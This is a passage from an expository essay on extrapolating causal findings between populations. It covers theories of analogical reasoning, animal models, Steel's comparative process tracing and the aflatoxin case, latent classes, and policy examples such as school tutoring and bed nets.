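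Another problem with simple induction is that it makes extrapolation easier for people who know less. Suppose one member of the school board has never visited the city's schools, and another knows about the homework clubs and the shortage of tutors. The second may have to hesitate, but the first has no compelling reason to doubt that the programme will work. Simple induction therefore permits her to extrapolate, and learning more about the schools could only take that permission away.

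A defender could add that the board must look for differences before it relies on the default. This is an improvement, because failing to find a difference is some evidence that there isn't one, provided that the search would probably have found it. But then the search justifies the conclusion, and the default adds little. Searching can also be hard, because, as *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* explains, researchers usually make trials only large enough to estimate an average, so a trial can rarely confirm that its effect has no moderators.

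How strong a reason must be should also depend on what is at stake. Suppose that tutoring costs 100 per child and is worth 150 if the result carries over and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it carries over, the board should buy only if 150p is more than 100, so p must exceed two thirds. If the gain were worth 1,000, p would only have to exceed 0.1. A doubt that lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6 should stop the purchase in the first case but not the second, whether or not anyone finds the doubt compelling.

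### Hesse's two kinds of relation

The board would have a better argument if it could point to similarities between the cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such an argument: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, and therefore T also has Q or a similar feature.

Guala adapts a version of the argument for animal experiments from the philosopher Paul Thagard. It has four steps, which Reiss reproduces: humans have certain symptoms, laboratory animals have the same symptoms, a factor X causes them in the animals, and therefore X causes them in humans. This version explains an outcome that researchers have already observed in the target population. The school board wants to predict the effect of a programme that its schools have never tried, so it has no such outcome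 to start from.

Both versions permit far too many inferences. The two cities share a legal system and a love of football, but neither similarity is a reason to buy tutoring. To remedy this, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy be set out as a table with two kinds of relation. The example below goes back to Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants.

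| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| supports life | may support life |

Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns. Vertical relations hold within one column, such as the causal relation between sunlight and life on Earth. Hesse held that a good argument needs causal vertical relations, and that the source and target must not be known to differ in the features essential to those relations. By these criteria, orbiting the sun supports Reid's conclusion because most life on Earth depends on sunlight, but having a moon supports it only if moons contribute to life.

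Vertical relations also explain why greater similarity can make an argument weaker. For example, one might argue that there may have been life on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the argument is stronger for that period because cold hinders life.

Hesse's requirement of a causal relation seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed objects attract laboratory electricity, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points, but the argument was good enough to justify an experiment.

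### Bartha's prior connection

Paul Bartha, who in 2010 published the most developed philosophical theory of analogy, starts from the vertical relations and sets two requirements. In the source, a clear connection, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical, must link the shared features to the further feature. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

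His geometrical example shows how this works. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Is the cube likewise the box with the largest volume for a given surface area? Counting the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes wouldn't help. One should look at why the result holds for rectangles. If the sides are a and b, then

4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)².

Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The perimeter fixes a + b, so the area ab is largest when a = b.

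A box with edges a, b and c has surface area 2(ab + bc + ca), so fixing the surface area fixes the sum of ab, bc and ca. Their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. If the principle about sums and products also holds for three numbers, the volume is largest when ab = bc = ca, which makes the box a cube. The principle does hold, but it needs a different proof. The analogy showed what had to be true of boxes for the conjecture to be correct.

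In the tutoring case, the connection is the path through corrected practice. The homework clubs and the difficulty of hiring tutors could both interfere with that path, so they are potentially critical differences.

Norton (2011) reports in *Analogy* that Bartha's second demand is only that there be "no compelling reason" against extending the connection. This is still simple induction, within a narrower range. A board that knew little about its schools would know of few critical differences. The low standard is suitable for deciding whether an idea deserves investigation, which is how scientists and mathematicians often use analogies. It is less suitable for deciding whether to spend a city's money.

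### Norton's facts of analogy

Norton doubts that any general schema can separate good analogies from bad ones. In deductive logic, an argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" is valid whatever A and B are. No form of analogical argument is reliable in this way. Simple schemas permit too many inferences, and more elaborate ones always leave part of the assessment to intuition.

Arguments by analogy can have the same form but differ in whether their conclusions are true, as Galileo's observations of the moon illustrate. Through his telescope he saw points of light in the dark area beyond the edge of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, mountain tops catch the sun before the valleys do, so he concluded that the moon has mountains and estimated their height. The moon also has dark depressions that resemble seas, but the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that they contain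 water.

Norton argues that Galileo was justified in concluding that the moon has mountains because light travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way there as on Earth. He calls this kind of fact a "fact of analogy". He holds that each analogical inference needs its own such fact, and that there is no general principle that things alike in some ways are alike in others. Once we know how light behaves on the moon, the comparison with Earth is only a convenient way to describe what Galileo saw.

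The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives no guidance when the common fact is unclear, or is what the argument is meant to establish. The school board is often in this position. It wants to know whether children in both cities respond to tutoring in the same way, so it doesn't help much to be told that its inference is good if they do. But Norton seems right about what would justify the inference, and a schema can still be useful as a list of things to check. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) takes this practical approach, with a model of the steps policy makers should follow when they argue from success in one place to success in another.

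### Which respects are relevant?

In 2005 Guala held that an extrapolation can be strong only if the experiment and the target are "similar in all relevant respects". Reiss replies that this standard would rule out every inference from animals to people, since no animal meets it. Guala later required only similarity in the respects that current background knowledge marks as relevant. Researchers can meet this weaker standard, but it depends on how much they know. If nobody has considered homework clubs, the two cities may meet it even if they differ in that respect.

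In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch tries to define relevance without reference to what people know. An analogy supports a prediction if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the predicted outcome. A difference is irrelevant if it does not affect the outcome against a given background of other circumstances. The background is important because the same difference, such as the language that children speak at home, can matter under one style of tutoring and not under another. The definition describes well what the board needs to find out, but the board must still establish which differences are irrelevant.

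Varied trials would help. Pietsch contrasts two views of how evidence accumulates. On the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view, every further success raises confidence in the next one. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a new case is valuable only because it differs from the earlier ones, and so rules out some shared circumstance that might have caused the result. If Keynes is right, the second city would learn much more from a few trials in cities with homework clubs and inexperienced tutors than from ten in cities just like the first, which would do little more than rule out chance. Keynes's view also explains why agreement among very similar medical trials is such weak support for simple induction.

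With enough varied trials, researchers could estimate how much each feature contributes to the effect. Reiss compares this with how economists price a new version of a product. They use the prices of existing products to estimate how much features such as speed and reliability add, and then work out what the new version should cost. A feature can be useful without being a cause. Buyers of an operating system don't care how many lines of code it has, but that number may be correlated with something they do care about. Similarly, researchers could relate the effects of tutoring in many cities to class sizes and tutors' experience, and then use the second city's values to predict the effect there.

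Reiss points out that this works only if the features combine in some regular way. If tutoring helps only where classes are large and tutors are skilled, adding up the separate contributions of each feature will mislead. Every additional feature also requires more trials, which are expensive.

### Do evolved differences rule out animal models?

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in the 1990s that the problem of relevance is especially severe for animal experiments. For researchers to predict from an animal how people will respond to a substance, the two species must share certain properties, those properties must be causally connected to the response, and the species must not differ in any other causally relevant way. LaFollette and Shanks thought evolution makes this last condition very unlikely to hold.

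Natural selection favours whatever does a job well enough, and different species can do the same job in different ways. Two species might both clear a poison from the blood but use different enzymes, and one set of enzymes might turn the poison into something more toxic. Organs also interact, so a difference in one can alter what happens in others. Rats and people both have livers that break down poisons, but this doesn't show that a particular poison will affect them in the same way.

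LaFollette and Shanks thought animal experiments could still suggest hypotheses to test on people. The discovery of the painkiller meperidine is an example. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people proved him right. The curved tails gave him a reason to run those tests, but were not enough evidence to justify prescribing the drug.

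Steel develops the reply that many conclusions don't require such a strong condition about differences. If people clear a poison twice as fast as rats, for example, the size of its effect will differ, but the poison may still be causally relevant to disease in both.

Evolution also explains why species are alike. Rats and people share ancestors and much of their biochemistry, so the argument from evolution does not by itself show that they differ in any particular process. And if the mere possibility of a hidden relevant difference were enough to block an inference, it would also block inferences from one group of people to another.

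These replies refute the claim that animal models can never support predictions about people, but they don't show which animal is a good guide for which compound. To judge that, researchers need to know something about the relevant processes in people. This leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, the worry that anyone who knew enough about people to make that judgment would no longer need the animal experiments.

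### Measuring similarity with latent classes

Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, considers this close to the analogical approach in spirit, but suggests that some extrapolations may be possible without comparing mechanisms. One way is to use latent class regression, a statistical technique that sorts an experiment's participants by how they respond to the treatment. Researchers then compare people in the target population with the resulting groups.

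A latent class is a group that researchers infer from patterns in the data, without deciding beforehand who belongs to it. In a simple version of the model, the outcome for a member of class k is

Y = aₖ + bₖ·X + error,

where X is again 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and each class has its own effect bₖ. Researchers fit the model with one class, then two, then three, and compare how well each version fits after a penalty for complexity. For each participant the model gives a probability of belonging to each class, and researchers assign her to the most probable one. They then look for measurable features that distinguish the classes.

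Koppenol-Gonzalez, Bouwmeester and Vermunt (2014) used latent class analysis in a study of memory in 210 children aged 5 to 12. The children had to put pictures back in the order they had seen them. Some sets contained pictures that looked alike, which confuses children who remember by sight, and others contained pictures whose names sounded alike, which confuses children who remember by words. When the researchers grouped the children by age, scores on the two tasks did not differ significantly, as if no age group favoured either method. The latent class analysis divided them into five classes. Two relied on words and two on sight, with one of each pair doing well and the other badly, and the fifth did badly without a clear preference. Younger and older children appeared in all five, so grouping them by age had hidden the differences.

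Such classes could guide extrapolation in medicine. Calfee and colleagues (2014) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, using a related technique that forms classes from patients' characteristics. In two separate samples they found two classes, one with more inflammation, lower blood bicarbonate and more frequent use of drugs to raise blood pressure. One sample came from a randomised trial that compared higher and lower air pressure at the end of each breath on a ventilator. In the class with more inflammation, 42 per cent of patients died with higher pressure and 51 per cent with lower. In the other class, 24 per cent died with higher pressure and 16 per cent with lower. A doctor elsewhere could measure the same characteristics in a new patient, see which class the patient resembles, and choose the pressure accordingly.

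This makes similarity measurable without requiring anyone to know why the classes respond differently. But it assumes that a person who fits the description of a class will respond as its members did. In a survey of 400 people about shoes, one class wanted cheap, fashionable pairs and didn't care about quality, and young women were over-represented in it. A shop that expected the same of a young woman in another city could easily be wrong if she was rich and the survey included no rich young women. Proponents of the method accept this risk because nobody can list every cause of a person's choices. In effect, they apply simple induction within each class, which is safer than applying it to a whole population but has the same weakness when a relevant feature is unknown.

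The classes may also be unstable. In the memory study, one statistical criterion favoured three classes and another favoured five, and the researchers chose five partly because they could interpret them. A new sample might yield a different number, so the classes need replication before anyone relies on them. Some participants will also be put in the wrong class, which makes the features that distinguish the classes look less important than they are. A description is useful for choosing a treatment only if it relies on features that can be measured beforehand. Calfee's classes also differed in how many days patients later spent off the ventilator, but a doctor choosing a ventilator setting can't know that yet.

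The tutoring trial would be a harder case than the memory study, in which every child did both kinds of task. The department could still look for classes of children whom tutoring helps more or less, but it has no child's score both with and without tutoring, so it would have to rely much more on assumptions about how scores vary within a class.

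## The extrapolator's circle and comparative process tracing

The extrapolator's circle threatens any attempt to justify an extrapolation by showing that the study system and the target are alike. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An experiment on the study system justifies a causal conclusion about the target only if researchers know that the relevant mechanisms in the two are alike.
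2. To know this, researchers have to know the whole mechanism in the target. *(Steel denies this premise.)*
3. Anyone who knows the whole mechanism in the target already knows whether the cause produces the effect there.
4. Therefore, whenever an experiment on the study system justifies a conclusion about the target, nobody needs the experiment.

The second city's school board could easily end up in this circle. Tutoring raised scores in the first city through corrected practice, so the board wants to know whether the same path exists in its schools. It could check whether tutoring leads to corrected practice there and whether corrected practice raises scores. But as Khosrowi points out, anyone who has confirmed every link in the target already knows that the treatment matters there. The board would have answered its question without the first city's trial. He also describes a milder version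 of the circle, in which the experiment is almost redundant because even a very different result would hardly have changed the prediction.

Premise 3 is open to doubt as well. A treatment can affect an outcome along several paths that work against each other, a problem that *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls masking. If the board knew everything about the path through corrected practice but nothing about stigma, it still wouldn't know whether tutoring raises scores overall. One could defend premise 3 by counting every path, and the strength of each, as part of the mechanism. But then premise 2 would require so much knowledge that hardly any extrapolation could satisfy it.

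Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target is enough if it covers the right parts. He also wants to explain how extrapolation can succeed when the study system and the target differ. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes the same method as his book, sets both tasks for any account of extrapolation from animals. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) says Steel thinks that Guala's earlier account fails at both. Guala treated the suitability of a study system as one more empirical hypothesis, and he did not specify where researchers should compare the mechanisms.

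### Comparing a few stages instead of all of them

Steel calls his method comparative process tracing. Process tracing means reconstructing the path from a cause to an effect step by step. Researchers look for distinctive markers, which are observable traces that are likely if a particular mechanism is operating and unlikely otherwise.

Researchers first trace the mechanism in the study system, where they can experiment freely. Then they identify the stages where the target is likely to differ in a way that would affect the conclusion. Examining every stage in the target would lead back into the extrapolator's circle, so they rely on what they know about similar mechanisms in related systems. Toxicologists, for instance, know that how a body breaks down a compound often determines whether it causes cancer, so they look there first. Finally, researchers compare the study system and the target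 at the stages likely to differ, or at a later stage that depends on them.

Khosrowi illustrates the last step with a chain of seven variables:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to a poison, Y is cancer, and the letters in between are stages in the body's processing of the poison. Suppose researchers have traced the whole chain in rats and suspect that people differ at Z and E. Suppose also that E is a bottleneck, meaning that C can affect Y only through E. The researchers then need only find out whether changes in C produce changes in E in people, rather than examine X, A, Z and B one by one. If they do, nothing between C and E blocks the influence, even if people use a different enzyme at Z. If they don't, something has blocked the influence, although the comparison won't reveal where.

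Researchers also need reason to believe that E affects Y in people as it does in rats. This gives them an incentive to choose a bottleneck as close to the outcome as possible, so that they have less to assume. But a stage very close to the outcome may be almost as hard to observe in the target as the outcome itself. For example, researchers can look for damaged DNA in human cells in a dish, but they can't give people a poison to see whether tumours develop.

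### The extrapolation theorem

Steel states the conditions for such an inference in what he calls the extrapolation theorem. In Russo's summary, it relies on two technical ideas. A disrupting factor is something that blocks every path from the cause to the effect in the individuals who have it, such as an enzyme that destroys all of a poison before it can do any damage. Mechanisms are positively consonant if none of them lowers the outcome while others raise it.

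Suppose that a substance promotes cancer in rats through mechanisms that are positively consonant. The theorem then implies that the substance promotes cancer in the human population if and only if some people have an undisrupted mechanism.

Some simple arithmetic shows why one susceptible group is enough. Let q be the proportion of people with an undisrupted mechanism, and let m be the average effect on them, which is positive. Everyone else has a disrupting factor, so the effect on them is zero. The average effect in the population is then

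q·m + (1 − q)·0 = q·m,

which is above zero whenever q is above zero. Researchers don't need to know q or m, but without them they can't tell how large the effect is. If m is 10, the average effect is 9 when q is 0.9 and only 0.1 when q is 0.01. The theorem therefore supports a claim of causal relevance and its direction, but not a claim about size.

The conclusion about direction depends on consonance. If the substance protected some people, the last term would be negative instead of zero. Suppose the substance harms half the population by 2 units each and protects the other half by 3. The average effect is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the substance would reduce cancer overall even though it causes cancer in half the population. As Russo summarises the theorem, researchers know that the mechanisms are consonant in rats, but to reach a conclusion about people, they must also assume that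 people don't have an additional path with the opposite effect.

Even a claim about direction can be read in two ways. Steel distinguishes comparative and monotonic readings of positive causal relevance. On the comparative reading, any dose within some range causes more cancer than no dose. On the monotonic reading, every increase in dose within that range causes more cancer. A poison whose effect levelled off at high doses would satisfy only the comparative reading.

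The theorem makes Steel's reply to LaFollette and Shanks more precise. Causally relevant differences between rats and people don't make the conclusion false as long as the poison harms some people and protects none.

Russo objects that the extrapolation is incomplete, because researchers can infer that a substance is causally relevant in the target without inferring the mechanism there. Several mechanisms could produce the same statistical pattern. How much this matters depends on what the conclusion is for. A regulator deciding whether to keep a mould poison out of food needs to know that it causes cancer, but a chemist looking for an antidote needs to know the mechanism.

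### Aflatoxin and liver cancer

Steel's main case concerns aflatoxin B1, the most common of the aflatoxins. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was the better guide to people. People exposed to the toxin were more likely to have hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. However, the populations studied also had high rates of infection with hepatitis B, itself a major cause of this cancer, so it was unclear whether the toxin had caused any of the cases.

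Researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. In phase I, the body converts the toxin into a compound that can damage DNA. In phase II, the body, if it can, makes that compound harmless.

| | Mice | Rats | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | same product, formed faster | same product | same product |
| Phase II | very effective at detoxifying it | much less effective | much less effective |
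| Liver cancer | not found in experiments | found in experiments | more common among exposed people |

Comparing phase I alone would have been misleading, because mice produce the harmful compound even faster than rats do. The important difference comes later, when mice get rid of it.

In rats, what remains of the compound binds to DNA in the liver at sites that contain guanine, one of DNA's four bases, and forms complexes called DNA adducts. Cells with these adducts have unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers found this effect in living rats and in cultured cells of several origins, including human cells. They also found these mutations in the activated oncogenes (genes that can drive cancer) of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes from all this that the rat is a better model than the mouse.

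Adducts and mutations come after both phases of metabolism, so they can serve as the downstream stage in Steel's method. If they appear in people who have eaten the toxin, phase II has not removed all of the harmful compound. Cultured cells provide weaker evidence, because they don't necessarily process a toxin as a whole liver would.

Observational studies provided evidence in addition to the comparison of mechanisms. Khosrowi notes that they found a significantly higher risk of liver cancer in exposed people, and that this association remained when researchers took hepatitis B infection into account. If the virus had caused the whole association, exposure to the toxin should have made no difference among people with the same infection status.

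Trott reports a further argument from Steel's book that the strength of the effect in rats may be a lower bound for its strength in people, because human cells formed more adducts than rat cells did. This argument goes beyond the extrapolation theorem and requires the extra assumption that each adduct is at least as likely to lead to cancer in people as in rats. Trott also notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, so the difference may have come from the conditions rather than the species.

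### Did the researchers need the rats?

Reiss (2010), in *Across the Boundaries*, a review of Steel's book, questioned whether the aflatoxin case escapes the circle. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue in detail that it doesn't. The evidence that phase I is similar in rats and people came from a study that included people, and the evidence about phase II also came from human material. Howick and colleagues argue that such studies make the ones on rats redundant. They also think that looking only at a bottleneck doesn't help, because researchers have to study the target to find out where its bottlenecks are and whether the later stages are similar.

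This argument wrongly assumes that any study of people answers the question about cancer. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that the phase II study measured no clinical outcomes and used only human blood samples in the laboratory. The criticism is fair, but it also explains why the rats were still useful. A blood sample can show how human tissue processes a toxin, but not whether the damage eventually leads to a tumour. The rat experiments could show that, because researchers could expose some animals, leave others alone and wait.

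We can check whether an experiment was redundant by asking what researchers would have believed if it had turned out differently. If exposed rats had formed the same adducts and mutations but had never developed tumours, toxicologists would surely have been less confident that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and more inclined to blame hepatitis B. The rat evidence therefore wasn't redundant, even in Khosrowi's milder sense.

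*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* offers a general account of how evidence from animals and people fits together. Researchers can often establish causation much more firmly in an animal than in people, because they can randomise and take invasive measurements. In people they may have only a correlation, which could be due to confounding, either by a common cause or by a rival cause that accompanies exposure. If the mechanisms are similar, the animal experiments make it more likely that the human correlation is causal. The combined evidence can be enough to support a causal conclusion about people even if each piece is weak by itself.

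The case avoids the extrapolator's circle, but it relies heavily on human data. It is less clear what Steel's method could achieve in a target population where nobody had yet been exposed.

### Missing and paradoxical mechanisms

Howick and colleagues raise another objection, which is harder to answer. Researchers can compare mechanisms at a bottleneck only if they have identified it correctly, and medicine has a long record of mistakes about mechanisms. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because they thought these beats increased the risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned 1,827 patients to one of three of these drugs or a placebo. When the investigators stopped the drugs after ten months, 4.5 per cent of the patients who took encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2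 per cent of those on placebo. The drugs had activated another, unsuspected mechanism that increased deaths.

The pharmacology paper argues that the heart drugs case is not a failed extrapolation, because doctors had predicted the outcome from a mechanism alone, whereas extrapolation starts from an effect that an experiment has already found somewhere. That seems right, since no earlier trial had found that the drugs saved lives. But the paper also describes a disaster that did follow animal experiments.

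The drug was TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. Researchers tested it on two species of monkey in which the part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence as in people. They found a dose that did the monkeys no observable harm, and gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of it. The volunteers suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction that damages organs. A later study suggested that the reaction was driven by a type of cell that has CD28 receptors in people but not in monkeys. People therefore shared the mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys, but also had a second one that the monkeys lacked.

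Cases like this do not refute the extrapolation theorem, because it doesn't apply when additional paths have opposing effects, and its conclusion is about causal relevance rather than safety. But researchers have to know whether the theorem's conditions hold, and comparing the mechanisms they already know about can't rule out one they have never noticed.

Howick and colleagues also argue that a mechanism may not behave consistently. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. Two populations might therefore share a mechanism and still respond differently. Howick and colleagues object that attributing every such paradox to some undiscovered factor assumes determinism, which would need its own argument. But a defender of Steel doesn't need determinism, because a mechanism can involve chance and still have a stable average effect, just as a loaded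 die has a stable average. A difference in that average between the two populations would undermine an extrapolation, and paradoxical reactions are a warning that there could be one.

Howick and colleagues do think that knowledge of mechanisms can help, often by giving a reason for caution. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. The liver breaks down this drug, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected a problem. Raising a doubt is easier than removing one, because a single difference at a crucial stage is enough for a warning, while researchers have to consider every path by which a drug might do harm before they can declare it safe. Aflatoxin was an easier case for Steel partly because the conclusion was that it is dangerous.

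### Extrapolation without process tracing

Guala calls comparative process tracing the best analysis of extrapolation so far, though he suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. His main example comes from auctions of leases on the American outer continental shelf. A lease is worth about the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. The winner has probably overestimated the lease's value and so paid too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

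Van Eersel, Koppenol-Gonzalez and Reiss (2019) recount in *Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes* how the economists Kagel and Levin tested this explanation in the laboratory in 1986. When they gave all the bidders public information about an item's value, bids fell, as they should if bidders had been overestimating. Kagel and Levin then examined data on real leases and found that companies had made higher profits on tracts about which more public information was available. The same change in information had the expected consequences in the laboratory and in the field.

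However, van Eersel and colleagues point out that this example does rely on a mechanism. Guala himself describes it as a comparison of information and prices "at a downstream stage of each mechanism". They agree with him that extrapolation without mechanisms is possible, but they don't think he has shown how. They think it is important to find a way because researchers in the human sciences often can't observe the relevant variables directly and have several plausible mechanisms to choose from. They propose comparing people in the target with latent classes.

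Research on cholesterol provides a better example of what Guala had in mind. In 1913, experiments on rabbits linked a diet high in cholesterol to atherosclerosis, a thickening and hardening of the arteries that can lead to heart disease. Researchers later found the same result in other species, although not in rats or dogs. They didn't yet know how cholesterol damaged the arteries, so they couldn't compare the mechanism with the human one. But the more the affected species differed from each other, the less likely the result was due to a peculiarity of any one of them. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls this robustness analysis. It resembles Keynes's argument that varied cases are more informative than similar ones.

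Mechanisms become important again when results differ between species. In the 1970s, the biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues found that a compound called compactin blocked an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol. It worked in cultured mammalian cells but had virtually no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and his company effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying how it worked and found that rats respond to the drug by making more of the enzyme, which cancels out its effect. This suggested that the drug would work in species without that response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Compactin was the first of the statins, which are now widely used to prevent heart disease.

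Rats were therefore a good guide to aflatoxin's effects in people but a poor guide to compactin's. Dogs were a good guide to compactin's effects, even though they had resisted the atherosclerosis that cholesterol causes in rabbits. An animal can be a suitable model of people only for a particular causal claim.

### Attributive and predictive extrapolation

In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and many had cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether the toxin had contributed to those cancers. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because it attributes effects already observed in the target to a suspected cause. The study of oil leases was attributive too, since the companies had already overpaid.

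A school board considering a tutoring programme has to make a predictive extrapolation. Nobody has tried the programme in its schools, so there are no effects to explain. Khosrowi argues that most extrapolations in public policy are predictive, and that comparative process tracing is much less help with them if researchers use only the quantitative observational data they usually prefer.

His example is a programme that hands out free bed nets treated with insecticide. Suppose that it reduced malaria in one population through the simple mechanism

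X → Z → Y,

where X is the number of nets distributed, Z is the number properly installed, and Y is the rate of malaria infection. Installation can't be taken for granted, because people in some places use the nets for fishing. Before distributing nets in a new population, officials want to know whether the mechanism would work there.

If some people in the target already had nets from the programme, officials could look for two patterns. Properly installed nets should be more common among those who had received one than in the population as a whole, and malaria should be less common among those with a properly installed net. But if nobody has a net, X and Z are zero for everyone, so neither pattern can appear. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the additional households wouldn't have nets either. Officials could create variation by handing out nets in a few villages, but that would mean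 running the experiment in the target, which leads back to the extrapolator's circle.

This argument is strong in the case of bed nets, but it applies less fully to tutoring. Children in the second city don't have the tutoring programme, but some already get corrected practice at homework clubs or from their parents. The mediator therefore varies, and the board could check whether children who get more corrected practice have higher scores. As usual with such comparisons, those children might also differ in other ways. Khosrowi makes a similar reply to the suggestion that officials could learn from past programmes. They would have to assume that the old and new programmes work through the same mechanism, which is as hard to establish as the original similarity.

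He recommends using other kinds of evidence. Officials could catch mosquitoes in the target area and test whether the insecticide kills them. Like testing aflatoxin on human cells, this examines one step of the mechanism without setting off the whole of it. To learn whether people would install the nets, officials could ask them what they would do with a free one. Someone who would rather use it for fishing can probably tell them so. Local experts may also know of customs that would affect how people use the nets.

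Interviews of this kind avoid the circle because they help rule out important differences but can't by themselves show how much malaria the nets would prevent. However, people may be wrong about what they would do, or may give whatever answer gets them a free net. Khosrowi recommends asking several sources, asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves, and making sure they have nothing to gain from a particular answer. There are also questions that no one could answer from experience. Parents may know whether they would hang up a net, but not whether treating their children for worms would improve the children's schoolwork.

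Qualitative evidence won't give the size of an effect either. But methods for calculating the size usually assume that a moderator works in the same direction in both populations, and qualitative evidence can support that assumption.

The school board could use the same approach. It could advertise the tutoring jobs and see who applies before it pays for any sessions. It could also ask children at the homework clubs whether they would switch to tutoring. The board would not learn how much scores would rise, but it might find out that the programme would have no qualified tutors.

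### Interventions that change the structure they act on

All these methods compare the study system with the target as it is before anyone intervenes. That can be the wrong comparison, because an intervention may change the target's mechanisms. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering. Trott contrasts them with the more familiar case in which officials get an unintended result because they misunderstood the system. A structure-altering intervention can make officials wrong about a system they understood well before they intervened.

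The irrigation project in Malaysia was of this kind. An economist who studied the village beforehand could have correctly observed that a larger harvest meant more work for field hands, and so predicted that a second annual crop would benefit the poor. But the project itself led landowners to turn to machines, which removed the link her prediction depended on.

Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. A statistical model may forecast an economy well while policy stays the same, but fail to predict the results of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions in response to it. According to Russo, Steel thinks this shows that many policies are a special kind of intervention, which researchers have to analyse differently, but does not think it is a reason to distrust social science in general.

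One way to do so is to look at the people who make up the mechanism. Steel describes social mechanisms as groups of interacting agents, usually in recognisable roles such as landowner and labourer, whose behaviour produces larger-scale regularities. Researchers can ask how the people in each role would respond to their new circumstances. A landowner who has to clear one crop in time to plant the next will want to harvest faster, and someone could have checked whether there were machines for rent. But this reasoning is fallible too, because people may respond in ways nobody thought of. Howick and colleagues imagine officials trying to repair the nutrition programme that failed in Bangladesh by delivering food directly to mothers. Husbands and mothers-in-law might resent losing control of the food and become abusive.

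Small trials are particularly bad at revealing changes of this sort. If a single family in the Malaysian village had grown a second crop, the demand for field hands would hardly have changed, and the feasts would have continued. A village that had already grown two crops a year for a decade would have been much better to study, even if it had been less like the target at the start.

The first city's lottery has the same limitation, since it gave tutoring only to some of the families who applied. The second city already has trouble finding teachers. If it put tutors into every school, it might have to take some teachers out of its own classrooms, and children's daytime lessons would get worse even though they had better help after school. To find out whether that happens, the board would have to look at a city that has run the programme at full scale for several years.

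## Steel's chain graphs for analogical inference

Comparative process tracing helps researchers decide which stages of a mechanism to compare, but it doesn't measure how strongly a finding about rats supports a conclusion about people. In 2010 Steel took a more formal approach, treating extrapolation as an argument by analogy and representing it with a chain graph, a diagram in which arrows and plain lines connect variables. He used these graphs to explain how an analogy can be spurious, how distinctive markers help avoid this problem, and how the extrapolator's circle arises. The tutoring example and numbers that follow are a reconstruction of these ideas, not Steel's own.

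### Arrows, lines and the Markov condition

In an ordinary causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to one of its direct effects. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables that one can reach from it by following arrows are its descendants. No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point, so statisticians call this a directed acyclic graph. The tutoring mechanism is a simple example:

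X → Z → Y,

where X is whether a child wins a tutoring place, Z is how much corrected practice she gets, and Y is her test score.

Lauritzen (2013), in *Causal Inference from Graphical Models*, states the Markov condition for such graphs: given its parents, each variable is statistically independent of all the others except its descendants. The only parent of Y is Z, so once a researcher knows how much corrected practice a child gets, learning whether she won a place doesn't help to predict her score.

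The condition also simplifies the joint probability of the variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* explains. By the rules of probability alone,

P(X, Z, Y) = P(X) · P(Z | X) · P(Y | X, Z).

The Markov condition removes X from the last term, which leaves P(Y | Z). In general, the joint probability is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its parents:

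P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

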